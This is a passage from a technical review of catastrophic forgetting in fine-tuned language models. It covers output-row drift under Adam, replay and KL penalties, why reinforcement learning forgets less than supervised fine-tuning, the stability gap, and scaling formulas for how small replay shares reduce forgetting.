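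Few attention and feed-forward weights have such small gradients, so the researchers also froze a matching number of weights there. That removed only 0.4% to 12.3% of the forgetting. The sixth model, with 160 million parameters, broke down at its chosen learning rate, and freezing did not help. At a lower rate, freezing the same group of output weights removed 68.8% of the forgetting.

### How softmax and Adam move those rows

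The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If p_t is the probability of token t, the gradient of the loss for that token's row is (p_t − 1)h when t is the correct next token, and p_t h when it is not. The row of an absent English token drifts as follows:

1. Each training step pulls the correct token's row towards h and pushes all the other rows away from it.
2. An English token that is never the correct answer in the Korean text only ever gets the push.
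3. The feature vectors of Korean text have a common component, so the pushes point in similar directions. They are tiny, because p_t is tiny.
4. Adam enlarges them. Its step for each weight, leaving out weight decay, is −η m / (√v + ε), where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. If the gradient stays near one value g, then m is about g and √v is about |g|, so the step is close to η however small g is.

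Suppose the gradient is 10⁻⁷ at every step and the learning rate η is 10⁻⁴. Plain gradient descent would move the weight by 10⁻¹¹ per step. Adam with the default ε of 10⁻⁸ would move it by 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁷ / (1.1 × 10⁻⁷), or about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is nine million times as far. After many such steps, the model gives English tokens scores that are too low, even in English text.

Separate input embeddings do not drift this way, because the rows of absent tokens receive no gradient. Han and colleagues also confirmed that the output rows of absent tokens move together. A single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of these rows' squared movement, compared with only 3% to 13% for the rows of frequent tokens.

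### Estimating the risk from token counts

This mechanism suggests a check that requires no training. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in the old evaluation text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. For Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, they report these values:

| New text | Vocabulary deficiency | Rise in loss on old text |
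|---|---|---|
| Maths | 33.9% | 0.043 nats |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 nats |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 nats |

The order was the same in two other models. The large jump for Korean is partly due to the learning rate, which was more than three times the rate for maths and code. When Han and colleagues trained the same model on code at the Korean rate, the old loss rose by 0.325 nats. Across ten configurations with different base models, the rank correlation between deficiency and forgetting was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 they had set in advance. So the measure can help rank new corpora for one model, but it does not predict how much that model will forget.

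### Slowing the drift during training

Raising ε slows learning most in the weights with the smallest gradients. In the example above, an ε of 10⁻⁴ cuts the step from about 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, while a weight whose √v is also 10⁻⁴ keeps half its step. Han and colleagues raised ε only in the output layer. The change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and on average the models learned Korean at least as well as without it.

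When the researchers extended the Pythia-410M experiment from three runs to six, the average reduction fell from 43.8% to 32.7%. Two of the six runs recovered little of the old performance and also learned less Korean.

Raising ε also worked well alongside replay. In a separate set of Korean runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a replay share of 1% removed 27.7% of the forgetting, the higher ε removed 69.5%, and the two together removed 79.8%. If each method had removed the same proportion of the forgetting left by the other as it removed alone, the total would have been 78.0%. So the two methods seem to reduce largely separate parts of the forgetting.

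### Repairing the rows afterwards

If the drifted rows were only blocking access to intact knowledge, correcting them after training should restore the old performance. Han and colleagues tested this by subtracting the shared drift from the rows of absent tokens. Even subtracting the best amount reversed only 0.7% of the forgetting in OLMo 2 1B, 2.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4.6% in Pythia-1.4B. Subtracting all of the shared drift harmed the models more than it helped them, with losses equal to between 7.7% and 133.6% of what they had learned from the Korean text.

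Their explanation is that the model had adapted to the drift as it happened. When they kept the shared drift but removed the rest of the movement in those rows, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, while the learning of Korean barely changed. The removed movement had apparently been compensating for the drift.

The failed repair rules out the simplest form of the access view, in which only the output layer is damaged. It doesn't prove that the old knowledge was gone, because a newly trained output layer might have recovered it.

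Successful edits are also weak evidence that the old knowledge had survived, because they put back part of the original weights, which restores old knowledge as well. Han and colleagues moved all of Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights halfway back to their pretrained values, which reversed 81.0% of the forgetting but also lost 29.9% of the new learning.

The edit by Palit and colleagues is stronger evidence because it removed only one direction from each matrix. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model also recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones. Palit and colleagues edited the attention and feed-forward layers after training on English facts, while Han and colleagues edited the output layer after training on Korean, so the two results may describe different kinds of forgetting.

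### When the new text uses familiar words

Han and colleagues found much less damage in the output layer when the new data used familiar vocabulary. They trained three models on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in English. Freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 27.9% to 44.8% of the forgetting, but also reduced new learning by 3.7% to 15.4%. Freezing the output layer prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two models and 11.6% in the third, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose input and output layers share their weights.

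Raising ε in the output layer removed 29.8% to 43.3% of the forgetting with KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart of Alpaca, compared with 5.6% to 14.6% with Alpaca itself. The output layer therefore seems to contribute more to forgetting because of the new vocabulary rather than the instruction format. Attention may also matter, since freezing it removed 42.7% of the forgetting in Pythia-410M on KoAlpaca. But freezing so many weights also changes how the output layer trains, so this result does not isolate the effect of attention.

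The drawback of freezing the feed-forward layers fits the overwriting view, because the same weights hold old abilities and learn new ones. No single choice of layers to freeze works for every kind of training. Zheng and colleagues propose freezing the bottom layers, but on Korean text, freezing the bottom six layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B increased forgetting by 2.5% and reduced new learning by 11.4%.

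### Testing whether knowledge is erased or unreachable

In both views, new training moves shared weights and gradients can conflict. The views differ on whether this movement destroys the old knowledge or only the model's access to it. Freezing weights during training cannot settle the question, because it can show that a drop in performance on old tasks depends on certain weights moving, but not what knowledge remains in the model after they have moved.

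Linear probes test the features directly. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used them in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* to study transformers trained on an artificial grammar. They then trained the models further on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules, and the models soon stopped using the other half in their output. A linear probe could still identify the symbols that the abandoned rules encoded. The probe's accuracy fell only after many times as much further training.

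The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate. Tripling the rate made the change in output come about three times sooner, as expected if the gradient keeps pushing in one direction. The loss of features came about nine times sooner, as expected if it comes from random variation between batches, which builds up more slowly. The loss of features is real erasure, but its main cause seems to be accumulated noise rather than a direct conflict between old and new data. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented this erasure.

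Relearning speed is harder to interpret. When Luo and colleagues retrained the models on the full grammar, the models relearned rules at three of its four levels faster than a new model could learn them, as long as the features were still intact. Most of this advantage disappeared once the features had degraded. But rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even while the probe could still detect the features. The model first had to undo its strong tendency to avoid those rules, so slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge was erased.

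Fast relearning does not prove that the old knowledge survived either. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. When retrained on French after 100 steps of English, the model recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English. The English-only model itself learned French faster than an untrained one, because some of its knowledge of English carried over. A relearning test therefore needs a comparison model that never learned the old material.

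Zheng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using invented facts, because practicing one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. Their 96% recovery is strong evidence that the facts survived. But their learning rate was very low, at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the run may have ended before much erosion occurred. The results of Masip and colleagues are more mixed, since much of the forgetting was shallow in their toy model but apparently less so in their vision transformer.

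The results so far suggest that sudden early losses are mostly losses of access and that erasure builds up over longer training. To settle how far this holds for large language models, researchers would need to apply several tests to the same checkpoints over a long run. They could teach a pretrained model a set of invented facts, then train it on other data and save checkpoints along the way. For the first test, they could retrain each checkpoint on half of the facts and test it on the other half. For the second, they could fit linear probes to each checkpoint's features. They could then run both tests on a copy of the model that never learned the facts. If a checkpoint could no longer state the facts but still did much better than the copy on both tests, the knowledge would be present but unreachable. If it did no better than the copy, and nonlinear probes found nothing more, erasure would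 be the better explanation.

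## Third view of the cause: nothing in the training objective protects old behaviour

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the new data. If a step improves the new task slightly and ruins the model's Spanish, the optimiser still takes it, because no Spanish text contributes to the loss. Marek and colleagues base their account of forgetting on this omission. They treat forgetting as drift in the model's outputs on old data, and argue that a loss term on old data prevents it unless the model lacks the capacity to hold both old and new.

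This account is compatible with the other two. Overwriting old knowledge and losing access to it both change the model's outputs on old data, so a penalty on those changes works against both. The account also implies that a large enough model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

### Two ways to penalise drift

The replay term in the loss L_new + λ L_replay can be either the ordinary next-token loss on replayed text or the KL divergence of the model's predictions from those of a frozen copy of the old model.

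If the old model wrote the replayed text itself, both forms have the same gradient on average. For a text x sampled from the old model,

KL = E[ln p_old(x) − ln p_new(x)] = E[ln p_old(x)] + E[−ln p_new(x)]

The first term depends only on the frozen model, so it stays constant during training. The second is the next-token loss on the old model's own text.

The two forms differ when the text comes from elsewhere. Suppose that after some phrase the old model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and that fine-tuning has only just begun, so the new model still does the same. The gradient for the score of "yes" is the model's probability minus the target:

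| Replay loss | Target for "yes" | Gradient | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, on any text | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token loss on the old model's samples | 1 in 70% of samples, 0 in 30% | −0.3 or 0.7 | 0 |
| Next-token loss on outside text, where "yes" follows half the time | 1 or 0, equally often | −0.3 or 0.7 | 0.2 |

The KL loss has no effect until the model's predictions drift. Next-token loss on the model's own samples also has no effect on average until then, but each sampled token adds noise. On outside text, next-token loss lowers the score of "yes" from the first step, so this kind of replay changes the old behaviour.

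### From digit puzzles to hardware code

Marek and colleagues first trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. With standard training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they repeated the sequence with self-generated replay, drawing fresh samples before each new task, the model kept all its earlier skills.

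Next they pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether it was applied on real or self-generated text, and next-token replay led to slightly more. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with full fine-tuning, so restricting the update did not protect the old behaviour here.

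In their largest test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model's original pretraining data is not public, and an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer prompts rather than write them, so they gave it only the marker that opens a text. It produced passages resembling pretraining data, including article openings and Python code. As an alternative, they used text from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, another language model.

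They measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated it with either kind of text, but next-token loss on the substitute text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Their likely explanation, which matches the last row of the table, is that this loss made the model learn another unfamiliar distribution on top of Verilog.

### When capacity runs out

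A loss term cannot preserve everything in a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that transformers store two to four bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and no mixture of the two languages gave a low loss on both.

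They then fine-tuned on Spanish with KL penalties of different strengths. A model of the same kind pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The saturated model could improve its Spanish only by giving up some English, and the penalty's strength determined how much. In further tests, every model reached a target loss on Spanish under a weak penalty, but with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily pretrained models still hadn't reached it after 100 passes through the data.

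Watts and colleagues propose a different reason that long pretraining makes models fragile, which is that it raises curvature. Both effects may operate at once. Joint training failed in the 6-million-parameter model, which suggests a real shortage of capacity, but Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss and did not measure the stored information directly. In their comparison across model sizes, adding replay reduced forgetting far more than making the model larger did.

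### Learning rate and training time

Even with spare capacity, forgetting depends on the learning rate. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models to the same English loss, then fine-tuned them to the same Spanish loss at different learning rates. Lower rates caused less forgetting, both with and without replay. But once the rate was low enough, cutting it further gave no benefit and proportionally increased the number of steps needed.

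Replay, which mixed old and new sequences in each batch, let the model train at high learning rates and reach the Spanish target quickly while avoiding most of the extra forgetting those rates cause. Replay can therefore save computation even where very slow fine-tuning would have protected the old behaviour without it.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog test used one with as many as a billion. Most also added only one new task. They are therefore weaker evidence about large models that learn many tasks in succession, because errors in generated replay could build up over those tasks.

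### Replay guided by task descriptions

When a model is given only an opening marker, its samples cover whatever it happens to write. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, instead had a frozen copy of the model generate questions and answers from a "task bank", a list of task descriptions with optional examples. Their bank covered four benchmarks: general knowledge, school maths, sentence completion and yes-or-no reading questions. They measured forgetting on four other benchmarks that were not used for replay.

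In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to classify the stance of a text, and its accuracy on that task rose from 52% to about 80% with or without replay. Without replay, mean accuracy on the four held-out benchmarks fell by 4.34 points. Replaying one old task barely helped, as mean accuracy still fell by 3.99 points. Replaying all four tasks in the bank raised it by 0.86 points with stored examples and 1.07 with generated ones. The variety of replayed tasks mattered more here than whether the examples were stored or generated.

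The 4-billion-parameter model could also help choose what to replay. When it picked two of the four tasks after receiving information about the new one, it kept 95.7% of the held-out answers it had previously got right, compared with 92.9% when the two tasks were chosen at random. The two smaller models did not show this advantage.

When replay examples replace new data, the model has fewer examples from which to learn the new task. Cho and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 256 examples for learning medical exam questions and, in the replay runs, replaced 59 of them (23%) with old-task examples. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the questions and the model generated only the answers.

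| Training examples | Gain on medical questions | Average worst change on a held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| 256 new | 1.17 points | −1.56 points |
| 197 new, 59 stored | 0.98 points | −0.88 points |
| 197 new, 59 with generated answers | 0.49 points | −0.68 points |

Each row averages only two runs, so the gap between stored and generated examples is uncertain. Part of the protection may also come from training on fewer medical questions.

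Average accuracy can hide much of the change. After one set of training runs on medical questions without replay, mean accuracy on the held-out tasks had risen by 0.05 points, but 3.56% of the answers on those tasks had changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. A slight shift can reverse a close choice between two answers, so these changes don't prove that the model lost the underlying knowledge. But a user who relied on the earlier answers would still notice them.

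In a single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model extended the bank with tasks it generated itself, and accuracy fell on the new task and on all four held-out tasks. On arithmetic word problems, it fell from 78.3% to 19.5%, partly because the model often failed to give a readable final number. There was no matching run with the original bank, so the result does not show that the added tasks caused the drops.

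### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also test the output-drift view. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns from a reward, such as one point for a correct answer. Researchers call this on-policy training when the model's current version generates the answers.

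Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use with many different settings. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. This seems at first to contradict the third view, because the reinforcement learning used no KL penalty or old data, so nothing in its objective explicitly protected old behaviour.

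Their explanation is that on-policy training favours solutions close to the original model. Suppose a task accepts any even digit as an answer, and the model gives 4 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the other 0.4. If training keeps only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, 4 will have a probability of about 0.83 and 8 about 0.17. The KL divergence of this solution from the original model is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. Supervised training that always gives 8 as the answer would produce an equally correct model, but its divergence would be −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the lowest KL divergence from the original model.

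They tested the idea on a small image network, which they first trained to label digits as even or odd in this flexible way and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. Supervised training on the correct labels that gave the lowest divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training algorithm was not the deciding factor.

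*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the general-knowledge score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks. Removing its KL penalty made little difference in most settings.

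They also trained models on the initial model's own correct answers to the new task's questions. This still caused severe forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each pass greatly reduced it. Data therefore does not protect old behaviour merely because the model wrote it. Self-generated replay also covers old inputs, whereas these answers covered only the new task.

### Where drift must be measured

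Later tests found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence on the new task. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, and Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another. It had only six data points for each combination of model and task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of the old task even though its outputs had diverged further.

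These exceptions damage the third view less than they may seem to, because that view concerns drift on old data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text, on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. With one reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 70.1% just after the model learned each task to 55.9% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The usual KL penalty, measured on the current task's prompts, hindered learning without reliably improving final accuracy across three model sizes.

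They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the mean KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts, along answers sampled from the old model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the change to 0.1. At 0.01 nats the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The formula identifies the right place to measure drift, but for long answers it is too loose to predict forgetting. A similar bound on prompts from earlier tasks motivates the replay method in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

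Divergence on new prompts is a usable proxy for divergence on old ones only when the tasks are similar enough. This would explain why reinforcement learning often protects old abilities without replay, yet fails on a varied sequence of tasks. The on-policy results support the idea that output drift matters, but also show that an explicit penalty on old data is not always necessary.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one probability distribution has to cover both an old and a new behaviour. Supervised training on new data alone drives the old behaviour's probability to zero, and adding old samples as a fraction λ of the data keeps it at exactly λ. In this case, a replay share of 1% would keep the old behaviour's probability at only 1%. But a language model's prompt usually indicates which behaviour to use, so the model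 can keep both. Bethune and colleagues found that a 1% share can protect far more than this analysis suggests.

A more serious challenge concerns how researchers chose their training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared two supervised runs that taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old abilities. For Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, they found supervised settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

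Chen and colleagues had also tried training on the initial model's own answers at a lower learning rate, but the model learned too little even with more passes. The smaller batches may explain part of the difference, because they allow more steps in each pass. Cho and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model could learn stance classification at a very low rate, gaining 12 points while keeping 97% of its correct answers on held-out tasks. At a rate 100 times higher, it kept only 33% and also got worse at the new task.

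A loss on new data alone therefore allows forgetting but does not make it inevitable. Careful training settings can keep the model near its old behaviour, at least on a single new task. Replay gives a direct signal when the model starts to move away from that behaviour, so it allows faster training.

### When generated examples can replace stored ones

Generated examples are enough when the old model can produce both the inputs and the outputs worth preserving. A base language model with spare capacity usually can, because it has learned to predict whole texts. Many instruction-tuned models may also be able to, if they can still write text like their pretraining data, as Llama did. An image classifier cannot, because it produces only labels, so it needs stored images or a separate image generator.

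Rare skills are harder to cover. If a skill appears in one of every 100,000 texts the model writes unprompted, a set of 10,000 samples has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Task descriptions can steer the model towards the skill, but only if someone knows to list it. Otherwise, stored examples are safer, if the buffer includes the skill.

Work on a large model also supports using both. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that combines attention with other kinds of layer, to Welsh, British culture and computer-terminal tasks. In trials on a 4-billion-parameter relative, fine-tuning lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1% without generated replay, but only to 88.2% with it. The maths score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without generated replay and to 81.1% with it. The replay prompts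 came from chat and instruction-following data, which may be why replay did little for maths.

Drayson therefore added some of the model's original training data to the final mixture. Old-model samples and original data together made up about 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the new terminal examples were very long. The finished model scored 94.0% on school maths, against 93.6% before the adaptation. The trials changed several settings at once, so they cannot show how much the original data contributed to this result.

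Stored examples with verified answers are also necessary when the new training should correct the old model's errors, because generated replay teaches the model to repeat its old answers, including the wrong ones. Generated replay also requires a copy of the model from before it lost the old behaviour, since a model that no longer produces that behaviour can't generate examples of it.

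## Why about one per cent of old data can be enough

With a replay share of 1%, the old data counts for only about a hundredth as much as the new data in the training loss. Whether that is enough depends mainly on whether one set of weights can solve both tasks. If so, the replay share affects how quickly training reaches that solution, but not the final result. Otherwise, the share sets the compromise between the tasks, and 1% protects very little of the old task's performance. Two models small enough to solve by hand show the difference.

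### Two weights: any replay share is enough

The first model multiplies two input features by the weights w1 and w2 and adds the results. Old inputs contain only the first feature and should give an output of 1, so the old task needs w1 = 1. New inputs contain both features and should give 0, so the new task needs w1 + w2 = 0. The second feature could be anything that marks an input as new, such as a German word. With squared loss, the two losses are

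L_A = ½(w1 − 1)² and L_B = ½(w1 + w2)²

After training on the old task, the weights are (1, 0). Each step on new data alone lowers both weights by the same amount, because both features are equally strong in the new inputs. Training stops when the weights sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The model now solves the new task, but its output on the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

With a replay share p, training minimises (1 − p) L_B + p L_A. Neither loss can fall below zero, and both equal zero at (1, −1), so this point is the minimum for every p between 0 and 1. A share of 1% therefore eventually gives the same result as 50%.

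The new task is learned much faster than w1 recovers. The error on the new task shrinks at a rate of about 2, so a step of size η removes a fraction 2η of it. After that, only replay moves w1 back towards 1, with a force of p(1 − w1). Each move slightly increases the error on the new task, and the gradient of the new loss then lowers both weights equally, which cancels half of the gain in w1. So w1 approaches 1 at a rate of only about p/2. The exact rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which add up to 2 − p and multiply to p(1 − p).

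With η = 0.1, the old task's output changes as follows:

| Replay share | Lowest value of w1 | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.51 (step 28) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.56 (step 19) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.72 (step 16) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### One weight: one per cent does almost nothing

Now suppose the model has a single weight w, the old task needs w = 0 and the new task needs w = 1. If a fraction p of the training data is replayed from the old task, the mixed loss is (1 − p) ½(w − 1)² + p ½w², which is lowest at w = 1 − p. With 1% replay, w ends at 0.99 and the old loss is 0.490, compared with 0.500 without replay. Longer training doesn't reduce the old loss further.

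This model fails because its input doesn't identify the task. The targets also conflict in the two-weight model, but the second feature lets that model give different answers to old and new inputs. A prompt usually lets a language model do the same.

Even when tasks conflict, a small share can help if the old loss is much steeper than the new one. Suppose the old loss in the one-weight model is ½κw², with a curvature κ of 100. The minimum moves to

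w = (1 − p) / (1 − p + pκ)

which is about 0.50 at a 1% share. The old loss falls from 50 to about 12, although the new task is now only half solved. Replay therefore acts most strongly on the directions in which a change of weights would do the most damage. In the two-weight model, the same curvature would make a 1% share act roughly like the 50% share in the table.

### The temporary drop after a task switch

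The table also shows a temporary drop in the old output at every replay share above zero. With 1% replay, the old output falls to 0.51 within 28 steps and then takes thousands of steps to recover. Real networks show a similar drop and recovery, which researchers call the stability gap.

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step, when most researchers tested only at the end of each task, and found that accuracy on earlier tasks could drop sharply during training. In their replay runs, half of each batch came from the buffer. On handwritten digits, with about 3% of the data stored, the lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged 73.0%. When they tested only every 100 steps, this figure appeared to be 91.3%. On CIFAR-10, with 2% stored, accuracy on every earlier task fell to 0% at some point.

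Their explanation matches the two-weight model. When training on the old task ends, the gradient on replayed examples is close to zero, so the first steps on the new task depend almost entirely on the new data. The replay gradient grows only after the model's outputs on the old task have become worse, and it then causes the model to relearn that task.

Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026), in *Neural Succession*, derive the replay share that would prevent this damage. When the gradients g_A and g_B conflict, a small step avoids raising the old loss only if the share is at least

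c / (‖g_A‖² + c), where c = −g_A · g_B

In the two-weight model, the share of old data needed to stop the old loss from rising is the new task's error divided by the sum of the two errors. After one step with 1% replay and η = 0.1, the new error is 0.802 and the old error is 0.099, so the required share is 89%. A 1% share is enough only once the new error has fallen to 1/99 of the old error, which is when w1 starts to recover.

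More replay makes the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks smaller but doesn't remove it. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on five image tasks and kept all the data from earlier tasks in the training set. Accuracy on the first task still fell sharply whenever a new task began. De Lange and colleagues varied the buffer size on the digit tasks and found that smaller buffers led to weaker recovery, but the drop remained even when every past image was stored.

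The drop seems to come largely from the route that training takes. In the two-weight model, a straight line from (1, 0) to (1, −1) would keep w1 at 1, but gradient descent goes by way of (0.5, −0.5). Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a path in small networks that learned to balance a pole. The networks kept training on all earlier tasks in equal proportions, yet all four learning algorithms produced a sharp drop after at least one task switch. The researchers then tested points on the straight lines between a network's weights at the end of one task and at the end of the next. Performance on the first task stayed high along these lines for two algorithms but fell for the other two, so an easy direct route may not always exist.

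Changing the path the weights take during training has proved difficult. In the two-weight model, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's constraint would block any further change in w1 after one ordinary step to (0.9, −0.1), and the old loss would stay at 0.005 instead of reaching 0.125. But on the digit tasks, De Lange and colleagues found a larger drop with this constraint than with replay. Hess and colleagues combined similar constraints with replay in a series of preregistered experiments and found no clear and consistent benefit.

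The choice of optimiser can matter more. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) compares several optimisers on the digit tasks with a buffer of 1,000 images. Plain gradient descent and Adam both reached a final average accuracy of 98%, but the lowest accuracy during training averaged 94% with plain gradient descent and 49% with Adam. Clearing Adam's running averages at each task switch raised its average low to 82%, which suggests that steps carried over from the old task cause part of the drop.

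Larger differences between tasks also deepen the temporary drop in accuracy. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on digits in three orientations. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but the average lowest accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Most of these experiments used small networks without attention. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that other researchers have seen a similar drop in continued pretraining of language models, and even between tasks drawn from the same distribution. If 1% replay works as slowly in a transformer as in the two-weight model, a short fine-tuning run could end before the old skill returns.

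### A formula for forgetting in language models

The most systematic evidence that 1% can be enough for language models comes from Bethune and colleagues. They pretrained transformers of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text and fine-tuned each one on 12 domains, such as emails, legal texts and program code, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text. They tested replay shares of 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, for 1,500 runs in total. The replayed text came from the pretraining corpus, without repetition.

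They measured forgetting at the point where each model did best on held-out text from the new domain. The following formula fits the rise in pretraining loss:

forgetting = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct tokens of new text, and p is the replay share. The constants A, B, E, α and β differ between domains. Forgetting grows with D because a model with more new text trains for longer before it starts to overfit, and so drifts further. Forgetting shrinks as N grows, and replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying N by 1 + Bp.

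For scientific papers from arXiv, the constants are α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. Take a model with 109 million parameters and 9 million tokens of new text:

- Without replay, the first term is 1523 × 9,000,000^0.30 / 109,000,000^0.74, or about 0.21. Adding E gives 0.27.
- At a 1% share, 1 + Bp is 6.44, and 6.44^0.74 is about 4. The first term falls to 0.05, and the total to 0.11.

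N and D have to be full counts. Entering them in millions would give a rise in loss of about 91, which is implausibly large, because a model that guessed at random among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of only ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. Bethune and colleagues do not give the unit of loss, but language-model training normally uses natural logarithms, so the results are almost certainly in nats. The typical probability of the right token in old text therefore falls by about 24% without replay and by 11% with it.

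Replaying 1% removes about three quarters of the first term but only 58% of the total. Replaying 5% would reduce the total only slightly more, to 0.08 nats. Replay cannot affect E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, because pretraining ended with a very low rate and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate undoes some of the benefit, even if all the text comes from the pretraining corpus.

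The benefit varies greatly between domains. For the same model and amount of new text, the formula gives these values:

| New domain | Forgetting without replay | Forgetting at a 1% share | Reduction in the first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 0.56 nats | 0.08 nats | 28-fold |
| arXiv | 0.27 nats | 0.11 nats | 4-fold |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 nats | 0.08 nats | 2-fold |

DM Mathematics consists of generated maths problems that look very different from ordinary web text, and its B is 9,135. Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data and causes little forgetting to begin with, has a B of 287. In the other nine domains, the constants imply reductions of 2.4-fold to 9-fold. The reduction also depends on α, so B alone does not predict its size.

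By the same formula, a 1% share of old data reduces forgetting on arXiv text as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. Without replay, the 1.27-billion-parameter model would forget 0.09 nats, less than the 109-million-parameter model forgets with it. Bethune and colleagues suggest that replay assigns a small part of the model's capacity to the old text, and that this part is B times more efficient because the pretrained features already suit that text. This is an interpretation of a fitted curve, since they did not measure how the models divided their capacity.

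The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.49% of the whole pretraining loss. But if that loss is around 3 nats, the error is about 0.015 nats, a noticeable share of a rise of 0.11. When the researchers fitted the formula only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the pretraining loss of larger models on larger datasets with an error of 0.83%.

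Replay hardly changed the loss on the new domain, as the two-weight model predicts for compatible tasks. When new text was scarce, a little replay improved results on the new domain by reducing overfitting.

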